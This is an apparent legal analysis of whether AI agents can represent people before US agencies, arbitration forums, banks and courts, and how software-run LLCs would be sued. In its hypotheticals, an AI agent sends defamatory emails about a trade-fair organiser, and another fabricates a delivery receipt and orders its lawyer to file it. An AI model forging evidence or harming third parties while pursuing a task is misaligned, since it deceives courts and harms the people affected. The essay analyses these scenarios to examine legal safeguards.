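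The rules for preparing tax returns are much looser. In *Loving v. IRS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the IRS could not use its power over "representatives" to license people who prepare returns for a fee. A preparer helps with a form but has no authority to act for the taxpayer. Tax software has done the same for decades, as does an AI agent that fills in a return. The agent would need a licensed individual working with it only if it began dealing with the IRS on the taxpayer's behalf.

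#### The Tax Court's examination

A taxpayer who disagrees with the IRS can go to the United States Tax Court, a federal court that admits non-lawyers to practise. It also lets an authorised officer represent a corporation, so not every federal court requires corporations to appear through a lawyer.

Non-lawyers who want to represent other people in the United States Tax Court must first pass a written examination. According to the court's *Statistical Information Nonattorney Examination* (2026), 14 of the 167 people who took it in 2025 passed. Over the last four sittings, going back to 2018, 65 of 634 passed, or about one in ten.

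Today's AI models might well do better, since a written test of tax law suits them. But the United States Tax Court's *Notice of Proposed Amendments to the Tax Court Rules* (2026), published in May, restates the requirements beyond the examination. An applicant must show good moral and professional character and normally needs two sponsors who already practise before the court. Sponsors are asked on a form how long they have personally known the applicant. Applicants also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they will conduct themselves "uprightly and according to law".

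Software could not sensibly make that declaration, and its supplier could not make it instead, because under the proposed rules the court will not admit "corporations or firms". The United States Tax Court also required candidates for its 2025 examination to sit alone in a room with a webcam. The exam tested what people know without help, which is a poor guide to how well they would supervise an AI agent.

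The proposal would close this route to anyone who has ever been admitted to a state bar, which would address the worry in *Merco* about disbarred lawyers returning as lay representatives. The Tax Court subjects the non-lawyers it admits to much of the discipline that lawyers face. They must follow the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, and a judge can suspend them for up to 60 days for misconduct during a hearing.

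### Social Security and immigration

The Social Security Administration, which pays American retirement and disability benefits, has a much easier test. Under the eCFR's *Representation of Parties*, the online text of the agency's rules as of July 2026, a claimant may appoint any non-lawyer who:

- can give "valuable help" with the claim
- has a good character and reputation
- has registered with the agency
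- is not suspended, disqualified or barred by some other law

The claimant and the representative both sign an appointment form. The representative may then submit evidence and "make statements about facts and law", which is much more than Ohio allows lay representatives to do at workers' compensation hearings.

The agency is stricter about fees, and a representative may charge only what it authorises. If the claimant wins, the agency can pay the fee directly from the overdue benefits, up to a quarter of them. Non-lawyers who want to be paid this way must have a degree or four years of relevant experience, pass an examination and a criminal background check, carry liability insurance and take continuing education. A neighbour can therefore help with one claim fairly easily, while anyone who wants to make a living from claims has a reason to meet the higher standard.

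The rules don't explicitly require a representative to be human, but they define an "entity", such as a company, separately from a representative. An entity can receive a fee that a representative has assigned to it, but it must keep a registered employee as its point of contact. The character test and the appointment form also make little sense for software. The agency would therefore almost certainly reject a form naming an AI agent, and probably one naming the agent's supplier.

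An AI agent can still do much of the work for a human representative. The representative must know the main issues and be familiar with the evidence, and may not make a false statement that they "should have known" was false. A representative who submitted an invented medical record would find it hard to blame the software. The separate duty to supervise covers employees, contractors and "any person assisting", which does not obviously include a program, but the ban on false statements covers most of what that duty would miss.

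In immigration cases, the Justice Department approves both the organisation and the individual representative. It recognises nonprofit groups that mainly serve people on low incomes, and accredits staff or volunteers whom those groups nominate. An accredited representative needs good character, broad knowledge of immigration law and adequate experience. Partial accreditation covers applications to the Department of Homeland Security, while full accreditation also covers the immigration courts. The Justice Department can discipline the representative and withdraw the group's recognition.

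A relative, neighbour or friend may sometimes also appear, unpaid and with the official's permission. An AI agent fits neither category. A recognised group could use one to prepare forms, but an accredited individual would still have to take responsibility for them. That responsibility matters more here than in most forums, because a careless answer about an old arrest can lead to deportation.

### Arbitration

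In arbitration, the parties take their dispute to a private decision-maker. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, runs the country's largest forum for securities disputes. FINRA (2026) reports that investors and brokers brought 8,707 customer cases there between 2021 and 2025.

FINRA's *12208. Representation of Parties* lets people represent themselves and lets a company appear through a "bona fide officer". Unlike the Ohio small claims statute, it does not stop the officer from arguing or cross-examining. If Harbor Cycles had a claim against its stockbroker, Keller could present the whole case, including arguments her AI agent had drafted.

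Anyone else who represents a party must be a lawyer, a law student supervised by a lawyer, or an unpaid non-lawyer. Paid non-lawyers could also appear until January 2024, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, approved a ban. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2024) explains that FINRA had found several allegations of misconduct by paid non-lawyers, but none against unpaid helpers or students. Some of the paid representatives had solicited investors aggressively. Courts had ordered some to stop in the middle of a case, and arbitrators had dismissed investors' claims because the representative was practising law unlawfully.

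This evidence is rather limited. Paid non-lawyers appeared in only about 1 percent of customer cases, and the order does not give the number of allegations or compare it with complaints about lawyers. The SEC had a stronger argument about remedies, because clients can complain to a regulator if a lawyer behaves badly but often have no recourse against a paid non-lawyer. The SEC accepted that some people with small claims would now struggle to find help. FINRA had acknowledged that a lawyer may not think a claim of $100,000 or less worth taking.

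The ban would apply to most AI businesses. An AI agent is not a "person" who can sign the required statement that nobody is paying for the representation. Its supplier could sign, but the statement would be false if the supplier charged a subscription. A nonprofit that offered an AI agent free of charge would have a better argument, though the rule seems to be meant for human helpers. An unpaid friend could also represent an investor and use an AI agent to prepare.

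Even an unpaid representative needs to check state law. FINRA does not allow anyone to appear if state law forbids it, so a FINRA representative lacks the protection from state law that Sperry had. The Illinois State Bar Association once considered a non-lawyer employee of a company who was representing investors. According to the Doss Firm, a law firm, the association accepted that arbitration hearings are less complex and formal than court, but still objected.

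FINRA asked for comments on its arbitration rules in March 2026, so the rules could change. The SEC would have to approve any amendment, and would presumably ask what recourse a customer has against an AI agent's supplier.

#### Commercial arbitration

Businesses that arbitrate against each other have more freedom to choose who represents them. The commercial rules of the American Arbitration Association let a party use a lawyer or "any other representative of the party's choosing", unless the applicable law prohibits it. England's Arbitration Act 1996 also allows representation by a lawyer "or other person chosen by" the party, unless the parties agree otherwise.

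The English statute's "other person" excludes software on an ordinary reading, but the parties can agree otherwise. The American wording does not use the word "person". Two companies could agree in their contract that each may have an AI agent argue its side, and an arbitrator would have little reason to refuse. A loser who had agreed to this would struggle to overturn the award, because the Federal Arbitration Act lets courts set awards aside only on narrow grounds.

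State UPL law is the main obstacle. Some states allow out-of-state lawyers or non-lawyers to take part in arbitrations, while others treat this as practising law. The parties cannot change that by agreement, for the reason the Supreme Court of Ohio gave when it refused to let clients waive its standards. But when both sides are companies that understand what they have agreed to, a state has less reason to protect them than it had to protect Telford's debtors.

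Commercial arbitration is probably where an AI agent could most easily argue a whole case openly. But it would be a poor guide to how AI agents would treat the public, because most parties would be businesses that could pay for a lawyer if things went wrong.

### Britain's claims management companies

In Britain, a company can hold a licence to represent people seeking compensation. Claims management companies handle claims over, for example, a badly sold loan or a workplace injury, usually in return for a share of the money. Since April 2019 they have needed authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator for banks and insurers. The regulated work includes finding claimants, advising them, investigating their claims and representing them.

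The FCA checks whether the company has suitable resources and people, and must approve its senior managers. It can fine a company or withdraw its authorisation, and it caps fees on many financial claims. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the company to pay compensation. The SEC found that customers of paid non-lawyers lacked these remedies.

The company that runs an AI agent can be authorised, though the agent itself cannot. The company could then use the agent to write to a bank about a mis-sold loan, and the customer could hold the company responsible if the letter was wrong. Its managers would have to show that they controlled the agent properly. The company would still need a separate legal authorisation or an exemption to conduct litigation in England.

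The British system fits AI agents better than an American licence for individuals does, because it regulates the business that designs the service and earns the money. But approving a company does not establish how well its software handles any particular claim.

### Card disputes and bank errors

Nobody needs a law licence to complain to a bank. A customer who disputes a card payment asks the card issuer to reverse it. If the issuer agrees that the complaint fits the card network's rules, it can start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant's bank. The merchant can then contest the chargeback with evidence. The issuer handles the chargeback, so the customer's representative only has to persuade the issuer.

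American law adds protections for consumers through Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, and Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers and debit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both, with an official commentary. Their rules on complaints deal more with what a complaint contains than with who sends it.

Under Regulation E, a report of a lost or stolen bank card is valid if it comes from "a person acting on the consumer's behalf", according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*. For example, somebody might call the bank while the customer is in hospital. The bank may ask the caller for documents showing that they are acting for the customer, but it is not required to.

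For other errors on an account, the notice must identify the customer and the account and arrive within 60 days of the statement. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* adds that a bank may require customers to give notice at a particular telephone number or address. It may also ask for a signed statement but cannot delay its investigation while waiting for one. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* explains that the bank may not reject the claim without a reasonable investigation, though it can skip the investigation if it corrects the error.

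A notice sent by an AI agent may count as the customer's own, even though the agent is not "a person acting on the consumer's behalf". It does if the agent is the customer's tool, which is how the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant. A bank that ignored a complete and timely notice because software wrote it would be taking a considerable risk.

The regulations require the bank to investigate and report the result to the customer, but not to answer an AI agent's follow-up messages, negotiate with the agent or let it log in. A bank could reply only to the customer, by post, and still comply.

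### Harbor Cycles' $300 charge

Harbor Cycles' AI agent disputed the charge for the trade-fair stand that Keller had cancelled. Most consumer protections do not apply, because the customer is a business. Regulation E covers only accounts held "primarily for personal, family, or household purposes", as BankersOnline's *Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)* reproduces it. Regulation Z's billing-error procedure covers consumer credit. When a banker asked how to handle such errors on business cards, BankersOnline's *Billing Error Claims for Business Card Accounts* (2019) referred the banker to the card issuer's own rules.

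Regulation Z's limits on liability for unauthorised use do cover business cards, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* usually caps that liability at $50. The cardholder owes nothing if somebody without authority uses only the card number, for example online. A company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms, but Harbor Cycles is probably too small for that.

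Keller could argue that the organiser lost its authority to charge the card when she cancelled. The regulation defines unauthorised use as use that gives the cardholder no benefit, by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Harbor Cycles got no stand, so it got no benefit. Authority is harder to settle, because it depends on state law and Keller gave the organiser the card details. The organiser may also say that its terms allowed a cancellation charge. An issuer would more likely treat this as a dispute over a cancelled service, which card networks' rules usually cover, than as unauthorised use.

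The difference affects what the issuer must accept from the AI agent. A report of unauthorised use "need not be initiated by the cardholder", as long as it contains the important information. To hold the company liable, the issuer must investigate reasonably. It may ask for a signed statement, but it cannot require one under penalty of perjury or reject the claim automatically because the cardholder refused a particular request. If the complaint is only about a cancelled service, who may complain and how depends on the issuer's contract with Harbor Cycles.

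So the AI agent may send the complaint unless that contract forbids it, but the issuer can refuse to discuss it with software. Keller can reduce the risk of refusal with a short signed note from the company that identifies the charge and authorises the agent to dispute it. The note should also specify whether the agent may accept less than $300. It would show the issuer that the company had approved the complaint, though it would not make the agent an attorney-in-fact.

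The agent should also say that it is software. If the issuer asks "Are you the account holder?" and the agent answers yes, the company has made a false statement to its bank in a $300 dispute. If the issuer wants to speak to a person, Keller can confirm the facts in a few minutes.

Rules against the unauthorised practice of law are unlikely to cause trouble here. Unlike Telford, who handled pending lawsuits, this agent is only telling a bank that its customer cancelled a booking. The software firm would come closer to breaking these rules if its agent began advising Keller on whether to sue the organiser.

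Banks can be this open partly because complaining takes some effort. An AI agent could dispute every doubtful charge on a thousand accounts overnight, and each merchant would have to respond or lose the money. Issuers may then ask for proof of authority more often, even without a change in the rules.

### Privacy requests in California

California law gives residents the right to see, correct or delete the personal information that many businesses hold about them. They can make these requests through an "authorized agent". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), in force since 1 January, define such an agent as "a natural person or a business entity" that the consumer has authorised. An AI agent is neither, but its supplier can qualify without a licence or examination.

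The business that receives the request may ask the authorised agent for proof of the consumer's signed permission. It may also ask the consumer to verify their identity or confirm the permission directly. It must not demand a power of attorney or make the consumer submit the request again in person. These rules come close to requiring the business to deal with the agent, a duty American banks do not have.

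A person can therefore sign a permission once and let a company's software send requests to dozens of businesses. Some businesses will still want to hear from the person. For example, before handing over specific pieces of information, a business may match three facts about the person and require a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. An AI agent with access to the person's email could easily supply the three facts, so the signed declaration is the more useful check.

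The authorised agent must also keep the information secure and may use it only to carry out the request, verify identity or prevent fraud. A supplier could not use it to train its next model. The California Privacy Protection Agency treats a breach of the regulations as a violation of the privacy statute, so it can enforce these duties, although nobody tests the supplier beforehand.

California already requires businesses to honor one kind of request sent by software. A consumer can set a browser to send an "opt-out preference signal", which tells each website not to sell or share their data. The regulations define it as a signal sent by a "platform, technology, or mechanism" on the consumer's behalf, and a business covered by the rule must treat it as a valid request. This works because the signal has a single meaning and the business loses little if it was sent by mistake. A request to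 delete someone's records can do harm if it is false, and for deletion requests the regulations rely on signatures and identity checks.

### The forums compared

The last column describes what an AI agent may do under current rules. Several entries are inferences, because few of these rules mention AI.

| Forum | Permitted representative | Must it be a human being? | Present position of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
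| IRS | Lawyer, accountant, enrolled agent; officer or employee for their own company | Yes | May prepare papers; cannot represent |
| US Tax Court | Lawyer; non-lawyer who passes the examination; officer for their own company | Yes, in effect; firms excluded | May help prepare; cannot be admitted |
| Social Security | Lawyer; registered non-lawyer of good character | Almost certainly | May help prepare; cannot be appointed |
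| Immigration agencies and courts | Lawyer; accredited representative; some unpaid helpers | Yes | May help prepare; cannot be accredited |
| US patent office | Patent lawyer or patent agent | Yes | May draft; cannot sign or hold an account |
| FINRA arbitration | Lawyer; supervised student; unpaid non-lawyer; company officer | Probably | May help prepare; paid AI services cannot represent |
| Commercial arbitration | Usually anyone the party chooses, subject to local law | Depends on the rules and the contract | Possible by agreement; largely untested |
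| British claims management | Authorised company or individual | No | An authorised company may use it |
| Card and bank disputes | Customer or anyone acting for them | No clear rule | May send a complaint; the bank may insist on the customer |
| California privacy requests | Individual or business entity | No | Its supplier may act; software may send opt-out signals |

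## Who speaks for an AI agent whose own conduct is in dispute

An AI agent that handles disputes for others can also cause one. Suppose Harbor Cycles' agent, while chasing the $300, emails other exhibitors to warn them that the trade-fair organiser is a fraud. The organiser loses bookings and wants to sue for defamation.

### Why an AI agent cannot be a party

The organiser cannot sue the agent, because software has no legal personality and cannot be a party to a case. As Michalski (2018) explains in *How to Sue a Robot*, robots are property, and anyone they harm has to sue the owner. The owner is less obvious when the agent is supplied by subscription. Harbor Cycles, the user, gave the agent its task. The software firm, the operator, may have built the agent on a model from a third company, the developer. The organiser would probably sue Harbor Cycles and the software firm together.

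Harbor Cycles and the firm are both companies, so each needs a lawyer in an ordinary court. Harbor Cycles' lawyer will argue that the software malfunctioned, and the firm's lawyer will argue that it did what Ruth Keller told it to do. Both lawyers will rely on the agent's logs, but neither has a duty to defend the agent, which is not unjust at present because the agent has nothing to lose.

Courts sometimes hear cases that name a thing as the defendant. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) mentions *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, from 1828, and a 1941 case against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". Such suits let a court decide what happens to goods when their owner is absent or unknown, without treating the goods as having rights. An owner who objects has to come forward.

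The law could change, as it did for corporations. In the 1840 *Slocomb* case, the bank's objection about its stockholders made sense because federal courts still decided which state a corporation belonged to by looking at its owners. Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a railroad company as a citizen in its own right. Michalski thinks robots may follow a similar path, though as a new category of litigant subject to only parts of the rules for corporations, children or animals. However, corporations already had property and human officers when courts began to treat them as separate litigants.

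### Next friends and a macaque's photographs

A party to a lawsuit needs standing (a sufficient stake in the dispute) and capacity (the legal ability to take part in lawsuits at all). A small child injured by a car has standing but lacks capacity, so a "next friend", often a parent, brings the case in the child's name. The next friend makes the decisions a client would normally make but does not become a party, and most federal courts still require a lawyer to argue the case.

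In 2015 the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) tried to act as next friend to Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia. Naruto had allegedly photographed himself with a camera that David Slater, a wildlife photographer, had left unattended. Slater published the pictures in a book, and PETA sued him for infringing the macaque's copyright.

In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that the macaque had standing under the U.S. Constitution, because the complaint alleged that he owned the photographs and had lost money. The judges were following an earlier decision of their court, about whales and naval sonar, which had accepted that animals could have constitutional standing, though they thought that decision was wrong. Naruto still lost, because the Copyright Act does not plainly authorise animals to sue. PETA argued that the Act does not expressly authorise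 corporations to sue either, but the judges answered that humans form and own corporations.

The court also rejected PETA as next friend. A next friend must show that the party cannot conduct the case, and must also show a significant relationship with the party and dedication to its interests. PETA had no closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal. In any event, the federal rule on next friends covers only a minor or an incompetent "person".

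PETA's conduct showed why the relationship matters. After the oral argument went badly, PETA settled with Slater, who promised a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities that protect macaques' habitat. PETA then asked the court to dismiss the appeal and erase the lower court's ruling, although Naruto was not a party to the settlement. The judges suspected PETA of trying to avoid a bad precedent, and wrote that it seemed to use Naruto as "an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals".

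Meltzer (2020), in *Can AI Sue in Federal Court?*, applies the decision to AI and concludes that the Constitution does not stop an AI system from suing, but that no statute allows it to. The statutory conclusion is convincing, but the constitutional one depends on a precedent that the *Naruto* judges urged their own court to reconsider. An AI agent would also have to allege some harm to itself, which is difficult because it cannot own property or feel physical harm.

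Finding a next friend for an AI agent would be harder still. The developer knows the agent best but may be a defendant in the same case, and a campaign group would have PETA's problem. A judge can compare what a parent does in a lawsuit with what is good for the child, but it is unclear what would be good for an AI agent in a dispute over a trade-fair stand.

### A company bound to follow software

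A company can be a party, and Shawn Bayern's proposal for an LLC without members would put software in charge of one. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, began from the observation that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives the method in four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member, which is roughly what a shareholder is in a corporation.
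2. The company adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs how it is run, under which it does whatever the software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The operating agreement turns the software's output into the company's decisions, so the software needs no legal personality of its own.

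The fourth step is the controversial one. According to Bayern, Scherer (2018) argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves, because statutes such as New York's define an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the New York definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets a company survive for a time without members. Virginia even allows an LLC to begin without members.

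Bayern is right that a definition is a weak basis for dissolving a company. Still, having no members temporarily is different from having none permanently. Wyoming, for example, gives the last member or that person's legal representative 90 days to name a new member, according to Dilendorf's *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021). This deadline suggests the legislature saw a company without members as a problem to fix.

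Bayern's fallback designs are harder to attack because they keep the members but remove their power. Two LLCs can each become the other's only member. Or a founder can recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to vote no. Bayern (2019), writing on Oxford's law faculty blog, asks whether such a company differs from one with no members. The difference hardly matters for running the business, but it matters a good deal in a lawsuit, because a judge can order a member to come to court and explain.

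Other critics accept the legal argument but dislike the result. LoPucki (2018) writes in *Algorithmic Entities* that Bayern "demonstrated" that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood this way, and warns that the survival of the human race may depend on preventing it. Several states, however, had changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code, as Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*.

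Bayern recognised that a software-run company would need a way to hire a lawyer, or it would lose lawsuits by default. He suggested programming a fixed procedure for this, or keeping a lawyer on retainer who is authorised only to respond to lawsuits. Today's AI agents can find a law firm and write to it without special programming. But the lawyer still needs instructions, which a retainer agreement doesn't provide.

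### The online organisation that nobody defended

In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO, an organisation that nobody would speak for. It was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs itself through shared software and online votes. Holders of its digital tokens could vote on how to run it. An ordinary company, bZeroX LLC, had set up the trading platform and handed control to the DAO in August 2021. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected this structure to put the platform beyond regulators' reach.

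Judge William Orrick held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose and no charter, and therefore a "person" under the commodities statute. Nobody appeared for it, which he called a "strategic decision" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). He ordered the organisation to pay $643,542 (CFTC, 2023) and permanently banned it from trading.

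The token holders had a good reason to stay silent. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who defended the organisation would identify themselves as a member and might become personally liable for what it did. The CFTC already considered anyone who voted their tokens part of the group, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*.

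Orrick did hear arguments against the CFTC from four outside groups with an interest in digital currencies, including the investment firms Paradigm and a16z. They filed friend-of-the-court briefs, and their lawyers attended the hearing. The groups could dispute the law, but they could not admit a fact, settle or promise that the platform would change. Because of the default, Orrick had to treat the CFTC's factual allegations about liability as true, which makes the decision a weak precedent.

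People voted on Ooki DAO's affairs, so it was not a company run by an AI agent. An LLC's limited liability would also remove the token holders' main fear, which was being held personally liable. But a company with no members has nobody who could appear in court.

### Fairwheel LLC gets sued

Suppose the supplier that beat Harbor Cycles in small claims court is Fairwheel LLC, a software-run company. Its three members signed an operating agreement that commits the company to an AI agent's decisions. They can overrule the agent only if all three agree, and each has promised not to interfere. A cycling club now sues Fairwheel in an ordinary Ohio court to recover the $60,000 it paid for wheels that never arrived.

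Fairwheel must appear through a lawyer, so the agent emails a law firm. *The Ethics And Practicalities Of Representing AI Agents* (Gottlieb and Isaacs, 2026) considers whether a lawyer can ethically take an AI agent as a client, but here the client is the company, which can hire a lawyer like any other LLC. The lawyer should first read the operating agreement to check that the agent's acceptance of her terms binds Fairwheel. The court may never ask about her authority, because under *Osborn* a lawyer's appearance is itself evidence of it. She could therefore conduct the whole case without the judge learning that her instructions come from software.

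#### Instructions and settlement

Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some version, covers clients that are organisations. The lawyer represents the organisation, which acts "through its duly authorized constituents". The official comment lists officers, directors, employees and shareholders as examples, and extends the term to persons in equivalent positions. An AI agent is not a person, so it is hard to call it a constituent.

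The lawyer could instead treat the three members as the constituents. On this view, the members gave their instructions in advance when they agreed that the company would do what the software determines, and the agent's messages only fill in the details. This fits the law's treatment of software as a tool and would let the lawyer act on routine messages. It does not work if all the members have left, because nobody is then using the tool.

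Settlement needs more care, because under the model rules the client decides whether to settle. If the club offers to accept $45,000 and the agent replies "Accept", the operating agreement probably makes that reply Fairwheel's decision. But the club's lawyer will not want Fairwheel to argue later that the software made a mistake, and would be wise to insist on the members' signatures. A federal judge can also require a party or its representative to be available to discuss settlement. Somebody would have to set a maximum sum before Fairwheel's lawyer could attend with authority to settle up to that amount.

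Under the federal rules, the other side can also make an organisation choose one or more people to testify on its behalf under oath. They need not be officers, but they must agree and must learn the information the organisation has. One of Fairwheel's members could prepare by reading the agent's records. A company without members would have to hire a stranger to do the same.

#### An order to file a false document

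The agent now sends the lawyer a delivery receipt and tells her to file it. The courier has no record of the delivery, and the agent's log shows that it generated the receipt that morning. She must refuse, because a lawyer may not offer evidence she knows to be false, whether the instruction comes from the client or from a program. If she had filed the receipt before finding out, she would have to correct the record, if necessary by telling the judge.

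Her duties inside the company are less clear. Rule 1.13 applies when a person associated with an organisation breaks the law in a way that is likely to harm it substantially. The lawyer must normally take the matter to a higher authority, if necessary the highest one, which in most companies is the board. The rule again refers to a "person", but a lawyer who ignored a forged receipt because software had made it would misunderstand the rule's purpose.

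At Fairwheel, the lawyer would write to the three members. They can stop the agent only if all three agree, and they have promised not to interfere. Bayern recommends such restrictions to protect the software from its owners, but they also obstruct the lawyer's main safeguard. A court probably wouldn't enforce a promise to stand by during a fraud on the court, but a nervous member may not know that.

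If the company had no members, the highest authority would be the agent that ordered the filing. In Bayern's pair of companies that own each other, the highest authority would be the second company, which might follow the same software. The lawyer could explain to the agent why the receipt is unlawful, and the agent might well withdraw the order. If it insisted, she could ask the court for permission to stop acting. Fairwheel would then need a new lawyer or it would lose by default, as High Country did, and the agent might not mention the receipt when hiring one. A judge could instead appoint a receiver, a person who takes temporary control of a company, so that the next lawyer would at least have a human to consult.

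### What legal personhood would change

If a legislature made AI agents legal persons, the trade-fair organiser could name the agent as a defendant. Whether the agent could speak for itself would depend on the kind of person it became. Alexander and colleagues distinguish between fictional persons that the law creates, such as corporations, and natural persons, whom it recognises. As a fictional person, the agent would presumably need a lawyer, just as Fairwheel does. It could claim the right in Section 1654 to conduct its own case "personally" only if the law treated it like a natural person.

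Alexander and colleagues think that courts may be able to manage today's disputes while treating AI as an object, but that this will become harder with some future systems. Meltzer wants Congress to let superintelligent AI sue, partly because a sentient being would deserve access to the courts. These arguments are about systems with interests of their own, and a court has little reason to hear a refund-seeking agent separately from its user.

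The opposing argument is that a company could blame its AI agent, leaving the injured party with a judgment against software that has no money. Oklahoma Representative Cody Maynard proposed House Bill 3546 partly to stop people using AI "to claim legal standing or avoid accountability", according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). Compulsory insurance could reduce this danger, but suing the user or the software firm is simpler.

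Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have passed measures against recognising AI as a legal person, as Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports. Tennessee's legislature passed SB 837 by large majorities in April 2026. The bill excludes AI from the state's definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The same site's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists it among the bills the governor signed.

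Maynard's bill passed the Oklahoma House and had cleared another committee by April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). It does not seem to have become law. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that Maynard hoped to bring back some of his ideas in new bills. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, a bill for the 2026 session, would also exclude AI from the definition of a person.

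A ban on AI personhood would not by itself affect Fairwheel, because the legal person is the company. Ohio's House Bill 469 goes further. It would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood", in the words of the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, and would also stop them from being managers or owning property, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, and will lapse unless it passes before the 2025–2026 legislature ends.

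Even a ban on AI managers might not cover Fairwheel, whose agent has no title and acts only because the operating agreement requires the company to follow the agent's decisions. Fairwheel's members might also have avoided a ban by forming the company in a state without one, since courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. An Ohio court would still control who appears before it, and could ask Fairwheel's lawyer to name the human who instructs her.

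## Whether the reasons for the corporate rule apply to AI agents

If Ruth Keller's AI agent tried to argue for Harbor Cycles today, an Ohio court would turn it away, because it is neither a lawyer nor an officer of the company. Whether courts should keep doing this depends on whether the reasons for the corporate-representation rule also hold for software. The argument that they do runs as follows:

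1. Whoever acts for another in a dispute can harm the client, the opponent and the court.
2. A licence reduces those harms, because it requires competence and loyalty and exposes the holder to discipline.
3. An unlicensed AI agent lacks these safeguards, as a company's lay officer does.
4. The law should therefore bar AI agents from representing others unless they have a licence.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a ban would prevent more harm than it causes. A client whose representative is turned away may have nobody else to represent them.

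### The company is the client, but the AI agent is the representative

The corporate-representation rule requires an artificial client, a company, to appear through a lawyer. An AI agent is an artificial representative, and its client may well be a human being who could have appeared alone.

Some of the reasons for the corporate rule therefore do not apply to AI agents. Harbor Cycles needs somebody to speak for it because a company has no body, but that does not determine whether software may do so. The argument that owners must accept the burdens of limited liability does not apply to a tenant with an AI agent, who never made that bargain. The worries about competence, discipline and other people's money do apply, because they concern the representative. But they are equally reasons for the wider ban on lay representation, which stopped Terry Drake from appearing for two human clients, so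 the corporate rule adds little to that ban.

The rule is also a poor way to choose among AI agents, because it sorts representatives only by whether they have a licence, and no AI agent can get one. It excludes an agent that checks every citation against court records as well as one that invents cases. Courts can be just as strict with people. The ACT Supreme Court counted David Mikhael's lack of a practising certificate against him despite his law degree. But Mikhael could apply for a new certificate, while a firm that improves its software can't apply for a licence for it.

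### Harm to the client, the opponent and the court

A representative can lose a client's good claim by missing a deadline or accepting a bad settlement. Early licensing laws were meant to protect the client. Kalish recounts that when the Illinois Supreme Court rejected an unlicensed agent's brief in 1841, it described the licensing law as a protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

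Opponents can lose money too. For *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, Strom (2026) interviewed lawyers who defend companies against people without lawyers. Kristin White, who represents employers, said such cases cost 10 to 15 percent more because these plaintiffs demand larger settlements and file more motions. She suspects that most of the ones she faces use AI. Minh Vu, who defends companies against disability claims, described opponents who answered her filings within an hour.

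White and Vu are paid to defend these cases, and their figures are impressions. Still, it is plausible that chatbots lead to more pointless motions. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings has a reason not to file them, but someone using a chatbot can write a twentieth motion with almost no effort.

In one California case, a man suing over single-character website names kept citing fake cases after apologising for earlier ones. The other side's lawyers asked for more than $210,000 for time spent on his filings, and the judge awarded them more than $66,000. He has appealed, and his opening brief is 456 pages long.

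That man was representing himself, and as Justice Tobriner noted in *Merco*, courts already cope with individuals who argue their own cases. Defence lawyers writing on the blog Product Law Perspective complain that judges read such litigants' papers generously and forgive missed deadlines.

The usual reply is that people who represent themselves bear the loss from their own mistakes, while a representative's mistakes harm the client. This is a good reply with respect to the client, but the opponent pays the same legal fees whether the mistakes are made by a self-represented person or a representative.

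The number of people an agent can represent makes a bigger difference. Telford, the Ohio debt negotiator, could handle only so many customers, but one AI agent can act for thousands of people at once. If it miscounted the days allowed for answering a lawsuit, it would make the same mistake in every case until somebody noticed. Its supplier could then fix the agent for every customer with one update, whereas careless lawyers have to be corrected individually.

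So the premise about harm is true, but how much harm a mistake does varies a great deal. If Harbor Cycles' agent mishandles the card dispute, the company loses $300, whereas money can't make up for a mistake in a deportation case.

### Whether lawyers do better than other representatives

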